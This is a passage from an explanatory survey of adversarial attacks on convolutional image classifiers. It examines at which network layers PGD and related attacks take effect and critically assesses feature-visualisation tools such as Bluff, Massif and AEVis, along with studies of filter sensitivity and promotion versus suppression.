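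Which layer has the largest growth factor also depends on how each layer's outputs are scaled. Doubling one layer's outputs and halving the next layer's weights to compensate multiplies the first layer's growth factor by four and divides the next layer's by four. Large factors at the logits could therefore partly reflect the large size of logit values, and the reported shares cover only attacked images. The comparison with harmless changes avoids this problem because rescaling affects both sides equally.

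Random noise is a fairer comparison for attacks than flipping or cropping. Flips and crops change most of an image's pixels a great deal, so the disturbance starts out large and has less room to grow than one limited to 8/255. When Yun and colleagues set the threshold from random noise alone, allowing 5 per cent false alarms, a score combining the largest growth factor with a test of the logits flagged 80 per cent of attacked images. With a threshold based only on flips, it flagged 98 per cent.

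## At what depth does an attack take effect?

The disturbance from an attack usually grows as it passes through a network, but the layer with the largest change is not necessarily the layer where the attack succeeds. Suppose the correct class leads by 1.5, and an attack raises three values in a late layer by 10, 10 and 1. The next layer subtracts the second value from the first, so the two changes of 10 cancel. It also multiplies the third value by 2 in favour of a wrong class, which raises that class's score by 2 and changes the answer. If we measured only the size of the changes, the late layer would stand out because of the two that have no effect on the answer.

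Restoring a whole layer doesn't locate the error either, because in a network without shortcuts, such as VGG-16, replacing all of a layer's attacked feature maps with clean ones restores the clean prediction at any depth. Researchers have looked for more specific signs, such as the depth at which attacks with different goals start to disturb different filters.

### Ten target classes

Zhang and colleagues also used their PGD attacks towards the ten CIFAR-10 classes to compare layers. For each target class, they listed the most sensitive tenth of the filters in a layer of VGG-16. They compared the ten lists with the total Jaccard index:

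J = number of filters on all ten lists / number of filters on at least one list.

The index is 1 if all ten lists contain the same filters and 0 if no filter appears on all of them. Zhang and colleagues report high overlap in the early layers and large differences in the late ones. They conclude that attacks with different targets exploit the same flaws early in the network and different filters later.

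The paper plots the index without giving its values, but an appendix to an earlier version lists the filters for five convolutional layers, based on 9,000 attacked images per target. The values in this table are derived from those lists.

| Convolutional layer | Filters in the layer | Filters per list | On all ten lists | On at least one list | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
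| 4 | 128 | 12 | 9 | 16 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 256 | 25 | 11 | 62 | 0.18 |
| 11 | 512 | 50 or 51 | 49 | 59 | 0.83 |
| 13 | 512 | 50 or 51 | 0 | 263 | 0.00 |

The first and last rows fit the conclusion well. In the first layer, the same six filters change most whichever class the attacker targets, and in the thirteenth, no filter is on every list. The eleventh layer does not fit, because its lists for different target classes are almost identical even though it is close to the end of the network.

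One possible explanation is that only about 49 of this layer's filters respond to images at all. They would then fill the list for any target, leaving fiftieth place to a filter that hardly changes. The lists fit this explanation, since the same 24 filters take places 26 to 49 in nearly the same order each time, while the filter in fiftieth place is different for almost every target. If this explanation is right, the high index reflects how few filters the layer uses. Recording which filters respond to clean images would settle it.

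The index is also strict, because a filter missing from even one list counts as unshared. Filters 353 and 371 of the thirteenth layer are each on seven of the ten lists but add nothing to the index. The table shows that the last layer's ten lists cover 263 of its 512 filters. Ten random lists of the same length would cover about 330, so even these lists overlap more than they would by chance. Zhang and colleagues also averaged the similarity over pairs of lists, which takes partial overlap into account.

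The paper also tests a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, using ten randomly chosen target classes, including goldfish, refrigerator and miniskirt. It again plots the index without giving numerical values and describes the same pattern of shared early filters and different late ones.

### What a shared list leaves out

The same six first-layer filters top every list, but this does not show that attacks specifically target them. Random noise might produce the same list, and Zhang and colleagues do not report lists for noise.

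Because sensitivity ignores the direction and position of a change, a filter can also score the same under two attacks but pass different maps to the next layer. In VGG-16, all later layers depend on the first layer's maps, so if two attacks on the same image lead to different answers, their maps must already differ at the first layer. Attacks with identical lists change the same six filters most, but the pattern of change within those filters could differ, as could the smaller changes in other filters.

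In the output layer, the most sensitive of the ten outputs was always the logit of the target class. This comes close to restating the attacker's goal of raising that logit above the others, though Zhang and colleagues say it uncovers the essence of targeted attacks.

### Heatmaps of VGG-16

Renkhoff and colleagues looked for vulnerable layers in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They drew five images from each of the 1,000 classes and attacked them with DLFuzz, a tool for testing neural networks. DLFuzz searches for a perturbation, within a size limit, that maximises

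Σcᵢ − c + λΣnᵢ.

Here c is the score of the network's original answer, the cᵢ are the scores of the leading alternatives, and the nᵢ are the activations of selected neurons. The constant λ sets how much the activations count. DLFuzz found an adversarial version for 48 per cent of the images.

Renkhoff and colleagues then multiplied each successful perturbation by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and generated Gaussian noise to match. For every convolutional layer, they used Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to mark the image regions that support a prediction. They compared the heatmap H of the clean image with the heatmap H′ of the altered one by cosine similarity:

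similarity = H · H′ / (‖H‖ ‖H′‖).

Two heatmaps with the same pattern have a similarity of 1, and lower values mean that the layer's focus has moved. On average, adversarial perturbations lowered the similarity more than matched noise did, and the drop tended to be larger in deeper layers. Block4_conv1 and Block5_conv1, the eighth and eleventh of the thirteen convolutional layers, stood out. Each directly follows a max pooling step. Renkhoff and colleagues call them more susceptible to attack than the others.

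Renkhoff and colleagues' count of compromised layers gives this claim little support. They count a layer as compromised when its deviation exceeds the median deviation under Gaussian noise, so noise alone would compromise a layer about half the time. They report that attacks at the lowest strength have about a 40 per cent chance of compromising any layer, which is lower than the rate for noise and so is not evidence of compromise.

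They also report a chance of 80 per cent, which would be a real effect. But they give this figure for strengths above 2 or below 0.25, and 0.25 is the lowest strength in their design, so it is unclear whether the weakest attacks compromised 40 or 80 per cent of layers. Elsewhere they write that the heatmaps deviate about as much at a strength of 0.25 as at 2 and 4, and that 0.5 and 1 form a separate, nearly identical pair. One would expect a quarter of a perturbation to disturb the network less than the whole of it. Without an explanation for this pattern, the differences between layers are hard to interpret.

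The choice of attack also matters, because DLFuzz's objective rewards activating the chosen neurons even when this doesn't help change the classifier's answer, whereas PGD maximizes only the loss. Some of the deviation could come from this extra activation, and the layers that stand out could depend on which neurons DLFuzz was set to activate. Repeating the comparison with λ = 0 would remove the activation term from the objective.

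A more basic difficulty is that Grad-CAM sends gradients back from the output, so a layer's heatmap also depends on the weights and active ReLUs of every later layer. Suppose an attack barely changes the feature maps at Block4_conv1, the eighth layer, but changes the answer from "cat" to "dog" in later layers. If each heatmap explains the network's current answer, the one for Block4_conv1 will now mark the regions that support "dog". The focus will appear to have moved in that layer, though the disturbance became large only later.

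Renkhoff and colleagues also found adversarial images that fooled the network without compromising any layer. They take this as a sign that an attack needs to compromise only a few layers, or none. It could equally mean that a shift in the heatmap beyond the noise median does not cause the error.

### Attacks built from one layer

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, approached the question from the attacker's side. An ordinary attack uses the loss at the network's output. They cut the network off at a chosen layer and attached a small extra classifier with two hidden layers of 200 units. It reads the layer's feature maps and estimates the probability that they come from a given class. The attacker then adjusts the pixels to maximise

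p(target class | attacked features) + η × ‖change in features‖₂ / ‖clean features‖₂,

where η is a small constant. The second term is the relative change in the layer, so it rewards moving the features away from their clean values in any direction.

Inkawhich and colleagues trained extra classifiers at many depths of three standard ImageNet networks: a VGG-19, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, in which each layer also receives the maps of earlier layers in its block. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and took ten steps. To see where an attack acted, they measured its disruption of each layer, which is the rise in the probability that the layer's extra classifier gives to the target class. If the attack raises this probability from 0.05 to 0.85, the disruption is 0.8.

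Attacks built from early layers disrupted those layers more than deeper ones. The network usually did not classify an image as the target class even when the image's early features resembled that class. But these attacks caused many other errors, including in networks they were not built on. Inkawhich and colleagues infer that later layers amplify an early disturbance, but not in favour of a specific class.

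Attacks that used the last layers caused the largest disruption in the last layers of the network they were built on, but not necessarily in those of other networks. The attacks that transferred best used intermediate layers and strongly disrupted features throughout. The best layer for transfer was the twelfth of sixteen residual blocks in the ResNet-50 and the end of the third of four dense blocks in the DenseNet-121. Counting only layers with weights, the best layer in all three networks is nearly three quarters of the way to the output.

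In a larger test with all 1,000 classes, Inkawhich and colleagues compared attacks from these layers with a targeted attack on the output that also used momentum, where each step partly continues the previous ones. The table gives the share of images that the second network misclassified and, after the comma, the share it assigned to the target class.

| Built on | Tested on | Attack on the output | Attack on the best layer |
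|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | 48.6%, 1.4% | 81.2%, 29.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 45.5%, 2.2% | 81.7%, 30.9% |
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 44.3%, 2.9% | 82.6%, 24.3% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | 46.7%, 1.3% | 78.9%, 15.9% |

Part of the advantage comes from the term that rewards any large change in the features. Without it, the attack produced the target class in 6.9 to 18.1 per cent of cases, still several times the rate of the attack on the output. In a separate test of untargeted attacks, using only this term to make the features of a chosen layer as different as possible was the best attack built on the DenseNet-121, by a small margin.

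Attacks built on the VGG-19 transferred poorly to other networks. In the smaller test, with ten classes, attacking its best layer made other networks predict the target class only 2.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 34 per cent for the DenseNet-121 and 18 per cent for the ResNet-50. Inkawhich and colleagues connect this with how well each network separates the classes. They counted how many small steps it takes to make an image's features look convincingly like those of another class, compared with its own, and found that the classes were much less separate in the VGG-19.

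The proposed explanation for the peak in the middle layers is that early features do not yet distinguish the classes well enough, while late ones are specific to one network. The outputs of the extra classifiers support this, since they begin to agree closely with the network's own output only after the best layer.

These results concern transfer, though, and the best layer to attack for transfer need not be the layer where an ordinary attack takes effect. These attacks change only the pixels, and the disturbance passes through all the layers. The choice of layer determines the objective the attack optimizes, and the success rate on a second network measures how well that objective works when the attacker cannot see that network's gradients.

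The disruption values within the attacked network are also biased towards the chosen layer, because the attack is optimised to fool the extra classifier there. That classifier is a small neural network, and an attack on an early layer can fool it with changes that have little effect on the layers above. The values from other networks are more reliable because the attacker did not optimise against their classifiers.

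The experiments also left out the networks' first layers. The earliest layer tested in the ResNet-50 was the fourth residual block. In the VGG-19, Inkawhich and colleagues started at the ninth convolution because disturbing earlier features had shown very little effect on classification. Their "early" attacks therefore can't be compared directly with results for first-layer filters.

### Attacks made with an image filter

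Warnecke and Rieck's attack seems at first to be evidence that attacks take effect in the first layer. It convolves the image x with a small trained filter k and adds the result to the image, giving x + x∗k. With a 3 × 3 filter for each of the three colour channels, the attack has only 27 weights, which are the same for every image. Training adjusts them to increase the network's loss on its original predictions, while a penalty on the squared size of the weights limits the perturbation.

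Warnecke and Rieck tested the attack on 5,000 images with a VGG-13, a ResNet-50 and an Inception-v3. They report a success rate for 3 × 3 filters of 30 to 80 per cent in one part of the paper and 45 to 94 per cent in another. At the stronger of two settings, filters trained on a different network were 69 to 102 per cent as successful as filters trained on the network under attack.

Since convolution is linear, a first-layer filter w gives the attacked image the output

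w∗(x + x∗k) = (w + w∗k)∗x.

Attacking the image is therefore equivalent to leaving it clean and replacing every first-layer filter w with w + w∗k, while keeping the weights of all later layers the same. The equivalence is exact except at the image's border and at the limits of the pixel range. This restricted change to the first layer is enough to make a network misclassify many images.

The ResNet-50 filter, which responds strongly to a one-pixel checkerboard and hardly at all to uniform areas, shows how drastic the alteration can be. If we scale the filter so that its largest weight has size 0.3, uniform areas come out 1.03 times as strong and checkerboard detail −0.90 times as strong. The first layer then receives the finest detail at nearly full strength but with light and dark swapped. (The 0.3 is only an example, since the published weights are scaled to a maximum of 1.)

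This shows only that first-layer outputs can carry a successful attack, which is true of every attack on pixels. The error itself may arise later. The swapped detail might disrupt a texture filter in the middle of the network, or slightly weaken the responses of hundreds of filters until another class scores highest. Warnecke and Rieck measured only the final answers, so their results cannot distinguish these possibilities.

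They also compared a simpler version, which subtracts the output of an ordinary edge filter, with noise of the same overall size. The noise worked better against the VGG-13, equally well against the ResNet-50 and slightly worse against the Inception-v3. They don't describe a similar comparison for the trained filters, so it is unclear how much those filters' success depends on the pattern of their weights.

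### Which accounts fit together

The early and late findings are compatible if the attack first changes the outputs of filters that react strongly to almost any perturbation, and later layers turn the pattern of those changes into evidence for a class. The same six filters would then top the first layer's lists for every target, while the thirteenth layer's lists would differ between targets. Coppola and Lee's finding that attacked maps from three first-layer filters can ruin a ResNet-20's accuracy fits this explanation, because later layers can turn the changes in those maps into errors. The finding that attacks on early features cause many errors but seldom produce the target class fits it too.

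The lists from late layers differ more, but in a plain network the first layer's maps already determine which class the network will predict, so the evidence does not show that attacks act only in late layers. Studies also locate the weak layers differently. Renkhoff and colleagues single out the eighth and eleventh convolutions of VGG-16, whereas Yun and colleagues found that the disturbance in ImageNet versions of VGG-11 and VGG-13 most often grew fastest between the image and the first stage. The two teams used different attacks and measured different things, so neither result refutes the other, but they give no reason to expect the same weak point in every network or under every attack.

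Swapping filter outputs between two attacks could test whether the shared early filters determine the target class. One would attack the same image twice, once towards "cat" and once towards "ship", and swap the first-layer maps of the six shared filters between the two runs. If the predicted classes also swap, those six maps contain the information that selects the class. If the predictions stay the same, that information must lie mostly in filters whose outputs change less.

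## What do pictures of the disrupted filters show?

To find out what a disrupted filter detects, researchers usually generate an image that strongly activates it. Das and colleagues collected such images in Bluff to explain how attacks on InceptionV1 work. For example, when PGD makes this network label giant pandas as armadillos, the attack activates a filter that seems to detect small brown birds, along with filters for scales and bumps. Pictures suggest many such explanations, but researchers have tested few of them by changing what the filters do.

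### How feature visualisation works

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the basic method. One starts with an image of random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the filter's activation, and changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it:

x ← x + η ∇ₓA(x).

Here x is the image, A(x) is the filter's activation, usually taken over its whole map, and η is the step size. After many steps, the image contains patterns that activate the filter strongly. PGD follows a gradient in the same way, but it raises the classifier's loss instead of one filter's activation, and the image has to stay close to a given photograph.

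For one window of filter V from the hand-worked convolution, the gradient is V's weights, which are 1 for the two left pixels and −1 for the two right ones. If all four pixels start at a grey of 0.5 and η is 0.1, the left pixels become white and the right pixels black after five steps. V's output rises from 0 to 2, and the picture shows the vertical edge that V detects.

For filters deeper in a network, this simple procedure produces an image full of fine noise. The noise activates the filter strongly, but nothing like it occurs in ordinary photographs. Olah and colleagues consider this noise closely related to adversarial examples. They attribute it partly to pooling and to convolutions with a stride greater than one, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

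Researchers therefore restrict the search. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image after each step, though this also weakens real edges. They can shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. They can also search only among images that a separately trained generator can produce, which gives the most realistic pictures but makes it hard to tell which details come from the filter and which from the generator.

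These restrictions matter for explaining attacks because they remove the fine patterns that an attack may use. A filter's visualisation can show a bird even though faint noise that looks nothing like a bird also activates the filter. An attack can therefore excite this filter without adding anything that resembles a bird to the image.

### Photographs and feature maps

One can also search a dataset for the photographs that activate the filter most, instead of generating an image. These photographs are realistic, but they can mislead when two things usually occur together. If they all show dogs on grass, the filter might respond to the dogs or the grass. Optimisation can help to separate the two, since it adds only what raises the activation.

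Each method can also correct a misreading of the other. The visualisation of one filter in the middle of InceptionV1 (number 143 in the layer mixed4a) shows eyes and downward curves, which suggests that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then generated several images for the filter, also optimising them to differ from one another. Some of these had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but all had a furry texture. The photographs that activated the filter most strongly broadly confirmed that it responds to fur, though they also included a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

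A feature map shows where a filter responds in one particular image. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced two tools, one that displays the activations in every layer as the network processes an image or video, and one that generates images for individual features. An attack changes the feature maps but not the weights, so a filter's visualisation and the photographs that activate it most stay the same. A picture of a "brown bird" therefore gives no information about an attack unless someone also measures how the attack changes the filter's response.

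### How Bluff connects the filters

Bluff combines these pictures with measurements. Das and colleagues attacked ImageNet photographs with targeted PGD at ten strengths, up to an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and recorded the filters' peak activations in nine layers of InceptionV1. Bluff draws the filters with the highest median peaks as a graph and groups them by whether they are important for the original class, the target class, both, or only the attacked images. It also highlights the filters that the attack excites or inhibits most.

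The lines between filters show how strongly a filter influences another in the next layer. To calculate the influence of filter A on filter B, Bluff convolves A's map with the slice of B's weights that applies to it, keeps the highest value, and takes the median of these values over many images. If A's map peaks at 3 and a single weight of 0.5 connects the two filters, the influence is 1.5.

This measure leaves out inhibition. If the connecting weight is −0.5 instead, A lowers B's input by up to 1.5. But Bluff uses the highest value in the result, which is zero wherever A is inactive, so it assigns the connection no influence. Das and colleagues see this as a way to filter out unimportant connections, but it also means the graph cannot show an attack exciting a filter that suppresses the evidence for the correct class.

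### Pandas, armadillos and snakes

In the panda example, PGD excites the "brown bird" filter. Das and colleagues suggest that armadillos look similar, with a small, roundish, brown body. In Bluff's graph, the excited filter leads to more activation in filters the researchers call "scales", "bumps" and "mesh", which support the armadillo class. They conclude that these pathways overwhelm the ones that normally lead to "panda".

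The other attack that Das and colleagues examine in detail makes the network label diamondback snakes as vine snakes. Some of the filters involved respond to snakes in general and matter for both classes, as one would expect. But the attack also excites several filters for blue, including one whose pictures show blue birds. They find this surprising because vine snakes are green. They interpret the blue filters as an alternative route to the filters for "green leaves" and "green bumps", which normally support "vine snake", and suggest that a defence could block such routes.

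The two explanations rely on different reasoning. The bird filter matters because birds resemble armadillos, but the blue filters matter even though vine snakes are not blue. Using both kinds of explanation, one could account for nearly any filter that an attack excites. A stricter approach would be to predict from the pictures which filters an attack will excite before looking at the measurements.

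### More unusual filters under the weaker attack

Das and colleagues also compared attack strengths of 0.1 and 0.5, looking at the 30 per cent most activated filters in each layer. They counted the filters that are important for the attacked images but not for clean images of either class.

| Original class and target | Strength 0.1 | Strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Diamondback to vine snake | 28 | 9 |
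| Ambulance to street sign | 42 | 16 |
| Panda to armadillo | 29 | 8 |

In the snake example, the pictures for these filters show spider legs, a blue bird and a car hood, among other things. Das and colleagues conclude that weak attacks combine many unrelated features, a tactic they call "death by a thousand cuts".

The stronger attack may produce fewer unusual filters because it imitates the target class better, not because it excites fewer filters overall. If the attacked snake images activate the same filters as real vine snake images, those filters count as important for the target class and are excluded from the comparison.

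The choice of images could also matter, because Bluff includes only successfully attacked images at each strength. A weak attack probably succeeds on fewer images, mostly those that were already hard to classify. If several of these images show a snake next to a car, a filter for car hoods would rank highly even without the attack. Comparing the attacked images with clean versions of the same images, rather than with the whole class, would rule this out.

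The counts are also puzzlingly high. Each attack strength has five filters per layer, so at most 45 across nine layers. A count of 42 would mean that hardly any of the top filters for the weakly attacked ambulances are among the top ten for clean ambulances or street signs. That seems unlikely in the early layers, where a weak attack changes little. Perhaps the display uses the lists for several strengths, in which case the counts depend partly on how Bluff builds its graph.

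### What a short list of filters hides

Bluff selects at most 25 filters per layer for any one attack strength, although the last of the nine layers has 1,024 filters. Das and colleagues justify selecting so few by noting that only a small minority of filters reach very high peaks.

But many small changes can add up to more than a few large ones. Suppose five displayed filters each raise the armadillo's lead over the panda by 0.5, and 400 others each raise it by 0.02. The displayed filters then contribute 2.5 and the others 8. The graph would show a clear path from bird to scales to armadillo, although most of the effect came from filters it omits.

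The graph also includes filters that respond strongly to almost every image, whether or not the attack changes those filters. The highlighting shows which filters the attack excited or inhibited, but not which of them favour one class over the other.

### Massif and AEVis

Bluff grew out of *Massif* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020), a prototype for the same network that sorted filters into suppressed, shared and emphasised ones and ordered them by the weakest attack that changes them. Its example is again a panda labelled as an armadillo, this time after a targeted fast gradient attack. A filter called "bumpy texture" receives strong input from three emphasised filters called "spider legs", "granular texture" and "a white hairy dog's face". A dog's face seems unlikely to help detect an armadillo's skin, so either the dog's-face filter responds to some texture in the fur or its name describes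 the wrong thing.

AEVis, a program first presented in 2018, works with single images. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applies an extended version to a ResNet-101. For each image, the program searches for a datapath, a small set of filters that is enough to preserve the network's prediction. In one example, the network classifies an attacked image of a panda as a guenon, a kind of monkey. The paper compares the attacked panda's datapath with those of the clean panda and a guenon. It is close to the clean panda's at the start of the network and close to the guenon's by the end.

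An expert who used the program traced this change to two failures. An early filter for black-and-white boundaries no longer responded to the outline of the panda's ear, and later filters then failed to detect the ear. A filter for animals' eyes also responded to a spot in the top right corner, and later filters responded as if a monkey's face were there. In another example, the network misclassified a cannon as a racket. Filters for the cannon's wheel stopped responding, while filters for a racket's net and throat responded to streaks on the ground and to the gun mount.

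Cao and colleagues also measured how often datapaths shift from one class to another in this way. They counted only attacked images whose datapaths moved steadily from the original class towards the target class through each of the last eight layers. In a test on 100 classes, about 4 per cent of attacked images met this criterion when each was compared with the most similar image of the target class. An older method of extracting datapaths found the pattern in only about 1 per cent. The criterion is strict, but on this evidence the panda and cannon example still can't be treated as typical of attacks.

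### Suppression and promotion

The panda in AEVis loses an ear and gains a monkey's face. Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured these two effects separately. They divided each attacked image into a grid and removed the perturbation from one cell at a time. For every cell, they recorded how far the true class's logit rose (d₀) and how far the target class's logit fell (dₜ), replacing negative values with a tiny positive number. Their promotion-suppression ratio is

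r = log₂(dₜ / d₀).

If removing a cell's perturbation raises the true class's logit by 0.5 and lowers the target's by 2, r is 2. Xu and colleagues say promotion dominates in a cell if r is above 1, suppression dominates if r is below −1, and the two are balanced otherwise.

Class activation maps mark the regions of an image that support a given class. When the cells were compared with these maps, the suppressing parts of the perturbation tended to lie where the clean image supports the true class, and the promoting parts where the attacked image supports the target class. When one region supported both classes, the perturbation there was mostly balanced between suppressing and promoting. In a picture of a badger that the attack turned into a computer, most of the perturbation promoted "computer".

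In the first of two further experiments that changed the attack itself, Xu and colleagues restricted it to the cells with the largest combined effect. For the Carlini-Wagner attack on a ResNet, this cut the number of altered pixel values from about 268,000 to 21,000. Most of the original changes were unnecessary, since the attack still succeeded on all images and the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation rose only from 0.697 to 0.727.

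They then restricted an attack to the region that supports the true class, so that it could mainly suppress evidence for that class. The restricted attack needed a much larger perturbation to turn a flatworm into a knot, with a maximum of 1.2 in a single cell instead of 0.25. Suppressing the true class was evidently not enough for this image. The restriction also limits where the attack can add evidence for "knot", so the result fits the idea that the attack needs to promote the target class outside that region.

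### Matching filters to labelled concepts

Xu and colleagues also looked for suppression and promotion in the filters of a ResNet-152. They used network dissection, which names filters by comparing their activation maps with human-drawn image labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes.

The method enlarges a filter's map to the size of the image and marks the places where the response is among the filter's top 5 per cent over the whole dataset. For each concept, it then divides the area where the marks and the label overlap by the total area they cover, with both areas summed over all images. If a filter marks 200 pixels, lamps cover 300, and 100 of these overlap, the score is 100/400, or 0.25. A filter counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

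That threshold is low. Two regions of equal size can reach it while sharing less than 8 per cent of their area. A filter that marked 5 per cent of all pixels at random would pass for any concept that covers a fifth of them. Few objects cover that much, but a colour might. A filter labelled a "lamp detector" may therefore respond to lamps only slightly more than to many other things.

In one example, an attack made the classifier label a table lamp as a studio couch. An early filter for orange responded less than before, which Xu and colleagues connect with the lamp's light. In the last block, filters for lamps responded less and filters for sofas responded more. In another example, an attack changed the label from airliner to seashore. Filters for airplanes responded less and filters for beaches responded more, while an early filter for blue kept responding, as blue fits both the sky behind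 the plane and the sea.

These changes in the last block are less informative than they look, because the network's answer depends directly on the filters there. An attack that changes the answer from "lamp" to "couch" almost has to weaken filters that support "lamp" or strengthen filters that support "couch". The changes in the early filters for orange and blue are more informative, but the evidence for them is only two image pairs.

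Xu and colleagues also ranked the filters by how much their marked regions changed under untargeted PGD. In most of their tests, the most sensitive filters matched labelled concepts better than randomly chosen filters did, and the connection was stronger in deeper layers. They did not repeat the test with random noise, so filters that match concepts well may react more to any disturbance, not just adversarial ones.

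### Where sensitive filters respond

Zhang and colleagues compared filters with high and low sensitivity using pictures of the image regions where they respond. For each filter, they took the five clean images that activated it most and cut out the region where it responded. Then they attacked the same images with untargeted PGD and cut out the region again. They show the three most sensitive and the three least sensitive filters from an early layer of a VGG-16 and from the last stage of a ResNet-18.

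On clean images, the sensitive filters responded to small, well-defined regions. After the attack, they responded more to the background and to other regions without clear meaning. The regions that the least sensitive filters responded to hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues take this to confirm that sensitive filters play a critical role in the error.

The comparison is partly circular, because the filters were chosen by how much their maps change. The pictures do add that a sensitive filter's response moves to other places rather than just becoming weaker or stronger. The choice of images exaggerates this movement, however. Each filter is shown on the five images that activate it most strongly, so almost any disturbance will weaken the original response and make other regions stand out. Random noise of the same size might have a similar effect.

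### How reliable are the pictures?

Most of the examples were selected, so they can show that a certain kind of change occurs, but not how common it is. The expert who used AEVis belonged to the team that had developed the attack. He picked two images out of 1,000, looking for cases that were neither too obvious nor too subtle. Das and colleagues describe in detail two of the nearly one million possible pairs among 1,000 classes.

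The filters' names are also a weak point, because people choose them after looking at a few pictures. The filter for fur shows how easily a name can be wrong, and some filters have no single correct name because they respond to several unrelated things. Network dissection relies less on personal judgement, but it can only choose among concepts that someone has labelled. If a filter responds to an unlabelled texture, the method will give it the nearest available name or none.

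Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, showed that someone who controls a network can change the pictures on purpose. They continued the training of an AlexNet with a loss that combined two goals:

α × (activation on each filter's top ten images) + (1 − α) × (change in the network's outputs).

Lowering this loss pushes a filter's response to its top images towards zero while keeping the network's outputs nearly the same. Doing this to every filter in the fifth convolutional layer left the network with 56.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56.5 per cent after the same training without the first goal. In the published examples, the filters' top images changed completely. One filter's top five changed from four peacocks and a bell pepper to two green mambas, a green snake, a tree frog and a police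 van. Training could also make images of a chosen class, such as goldfish, appear among the top images of all the filters in a layer.

One reply is that this manipulation requires changing the weights. As far as anyone knows, nobody had tampered with the InceptionV1 in Bluff, so its pictures are not deceptive in this sense. Another reply is that the manipulation also changed how the filters behave, so the new pictures are not a failure of the visualization method. Nanfack and colleagues ranked a large set of images by each filter's activation before and after the manipulation. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.53 in the fifth layer, compared with 0.97 after ordinary training.

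The correlation varies a lot between filters, though. It was 0.64 for the peacock filter, so that filter still ordered most images much as before, even though its top images suggested a different subject. It was only 0.07 for a filter whose top images changed from mostly terriers to barrels and a saltshaker. Top images show a filter's extreme responses, which can change much more than its ordinary ones.

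An ordinary network has the same weakness. Suppose photographs of brown birds raise a filter's peak to 20, and an attack raises it from 2 to 5 on pictures of pandas. The bird photographs show what produces 20, but many other things may produce 5. A simple remedy is to look at dataset examples across the whole range of activations, which Olah and colleagues mention as an advantage of such examples. For the attacked pandas, the relevant photographs are those that raise the peak to about 5. If these also show birds, the filter's name becomes more credible.

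Sharper or more realistic visualisations would make it easier to recognise what activates a filter most, but they would not show whether the filter's response affects the classifier's prediction.

### Which explanations have researchers tested?

The chain from "brown bird" to "armadillo" is untested, and so is the role of the blue filters in the snake example. Das and colleagues planned to let users of Massif and Bluff delete filters and see how the prediction changes, but neither paper reports results. Bluff's measure of influence shows that a strong signal passes from one filter to the next, but removing that signal might not change the prediction if other filters supply enough evidence for "armadillo".

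AEVis comes somewhat closer to an intervention. It scales down the feature maps of an earlier layer to find the smallest set that still reproduces a filter's response. This identified the filter for black-and-white boundaries as the main contributor to the network's failure to detect the panda's ear. But Cao and colleagues do not report replacing that filter's map in the attacked run with its map from the clean image, which would show whether the network then detects the ear and classifies the image as a panda.

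The evidence for suppression and promotion is stronger at the level of pixels, because Xu and colleagues removed parts of the perturbation and measured both logits. In their one intervention on filters, they took ten filters from the last convolutional layer of their ResNet that were both sensitive to attacks and matched to a concept, and set them to zero. The table compares the network's accuracy after this change with its accuracy after setting ten random filters to zero. They attacked 1,000 test images with PGD, using different numbers of steps.

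| Filters set to zero | Clean images | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 41.7% | 31.0% | 18.8% | 15.7% |
| Ten random filters | 77.0% | 40.5% | 28.7% | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Ten sensitive filters with concepts | 75.9% | 60.1% | 51.5% | 39.7% | 33.6% |

Accuracy under the strongest attack more than doubled, while accuracy on clean images fell by 2.3 percentage points, which is a large effect for ten filters in a layer of 2,048. This is better evidence than any of the pictures that particular filters account for much of the attack's effect. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues got a small gain from turning down the most sensitive tenth of the filters in a VGG-16.

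Xu and colleagues do not state whether they computed the attacks against the altered network or the original one. If they used the original, an attacker who knew about the missing filters might do much better. They also did not try removing ten equally sensitive filters that match no concept, so the gain may come from the filters' sensitivity rather than from what they detect.

The clearest test of an explanation drawn from pictures used visible patches instead of small perturbations. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) generated images for typical combinations of filter activations in InceptionV1, rather than for single filters. One of the images that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" resembled both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's teeth and pink mouth. They predicted that a baseball would make the network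 mistake a whale for a shark. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale had that effect, and a larger one changed the answer to "baseball".

Carter and colleagues made similar predictions for other pairs of classes and tested ten patches on 1,000 images each. The patches changed the classifier's answer to the intended class in about two out of five cases, or one in two when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. They also tested patches of random noise to check that the effect did not come from covering part of the original object. They note that not every pair of classes yields a working patch.

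The baseball works because the network responds to something that merely looks like part of the target class, which is much the same reason Das and colleagues give for the brown bird. The pictures led to a correct prediction about the baseball. A comparable test for the panda would be to paste a small brown bird into clean photographs of pandas and see whether the score for "armadillo" rises more than it does with a patch of noise. That would test the filter's link to the armadillo class, but not whether PGD relies on it.

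## Are single filters the right unit for explaining attacks?

Suppose 100 filters each feed the wrong class's logit with a weight of 1, and an attack raises each filter's output by 0.1. The logit rises by 10, but a ranking of the filters would show 100 equally small changes. This attack would be simpler to describe as one large change to a combination of filters.

### The case for filters

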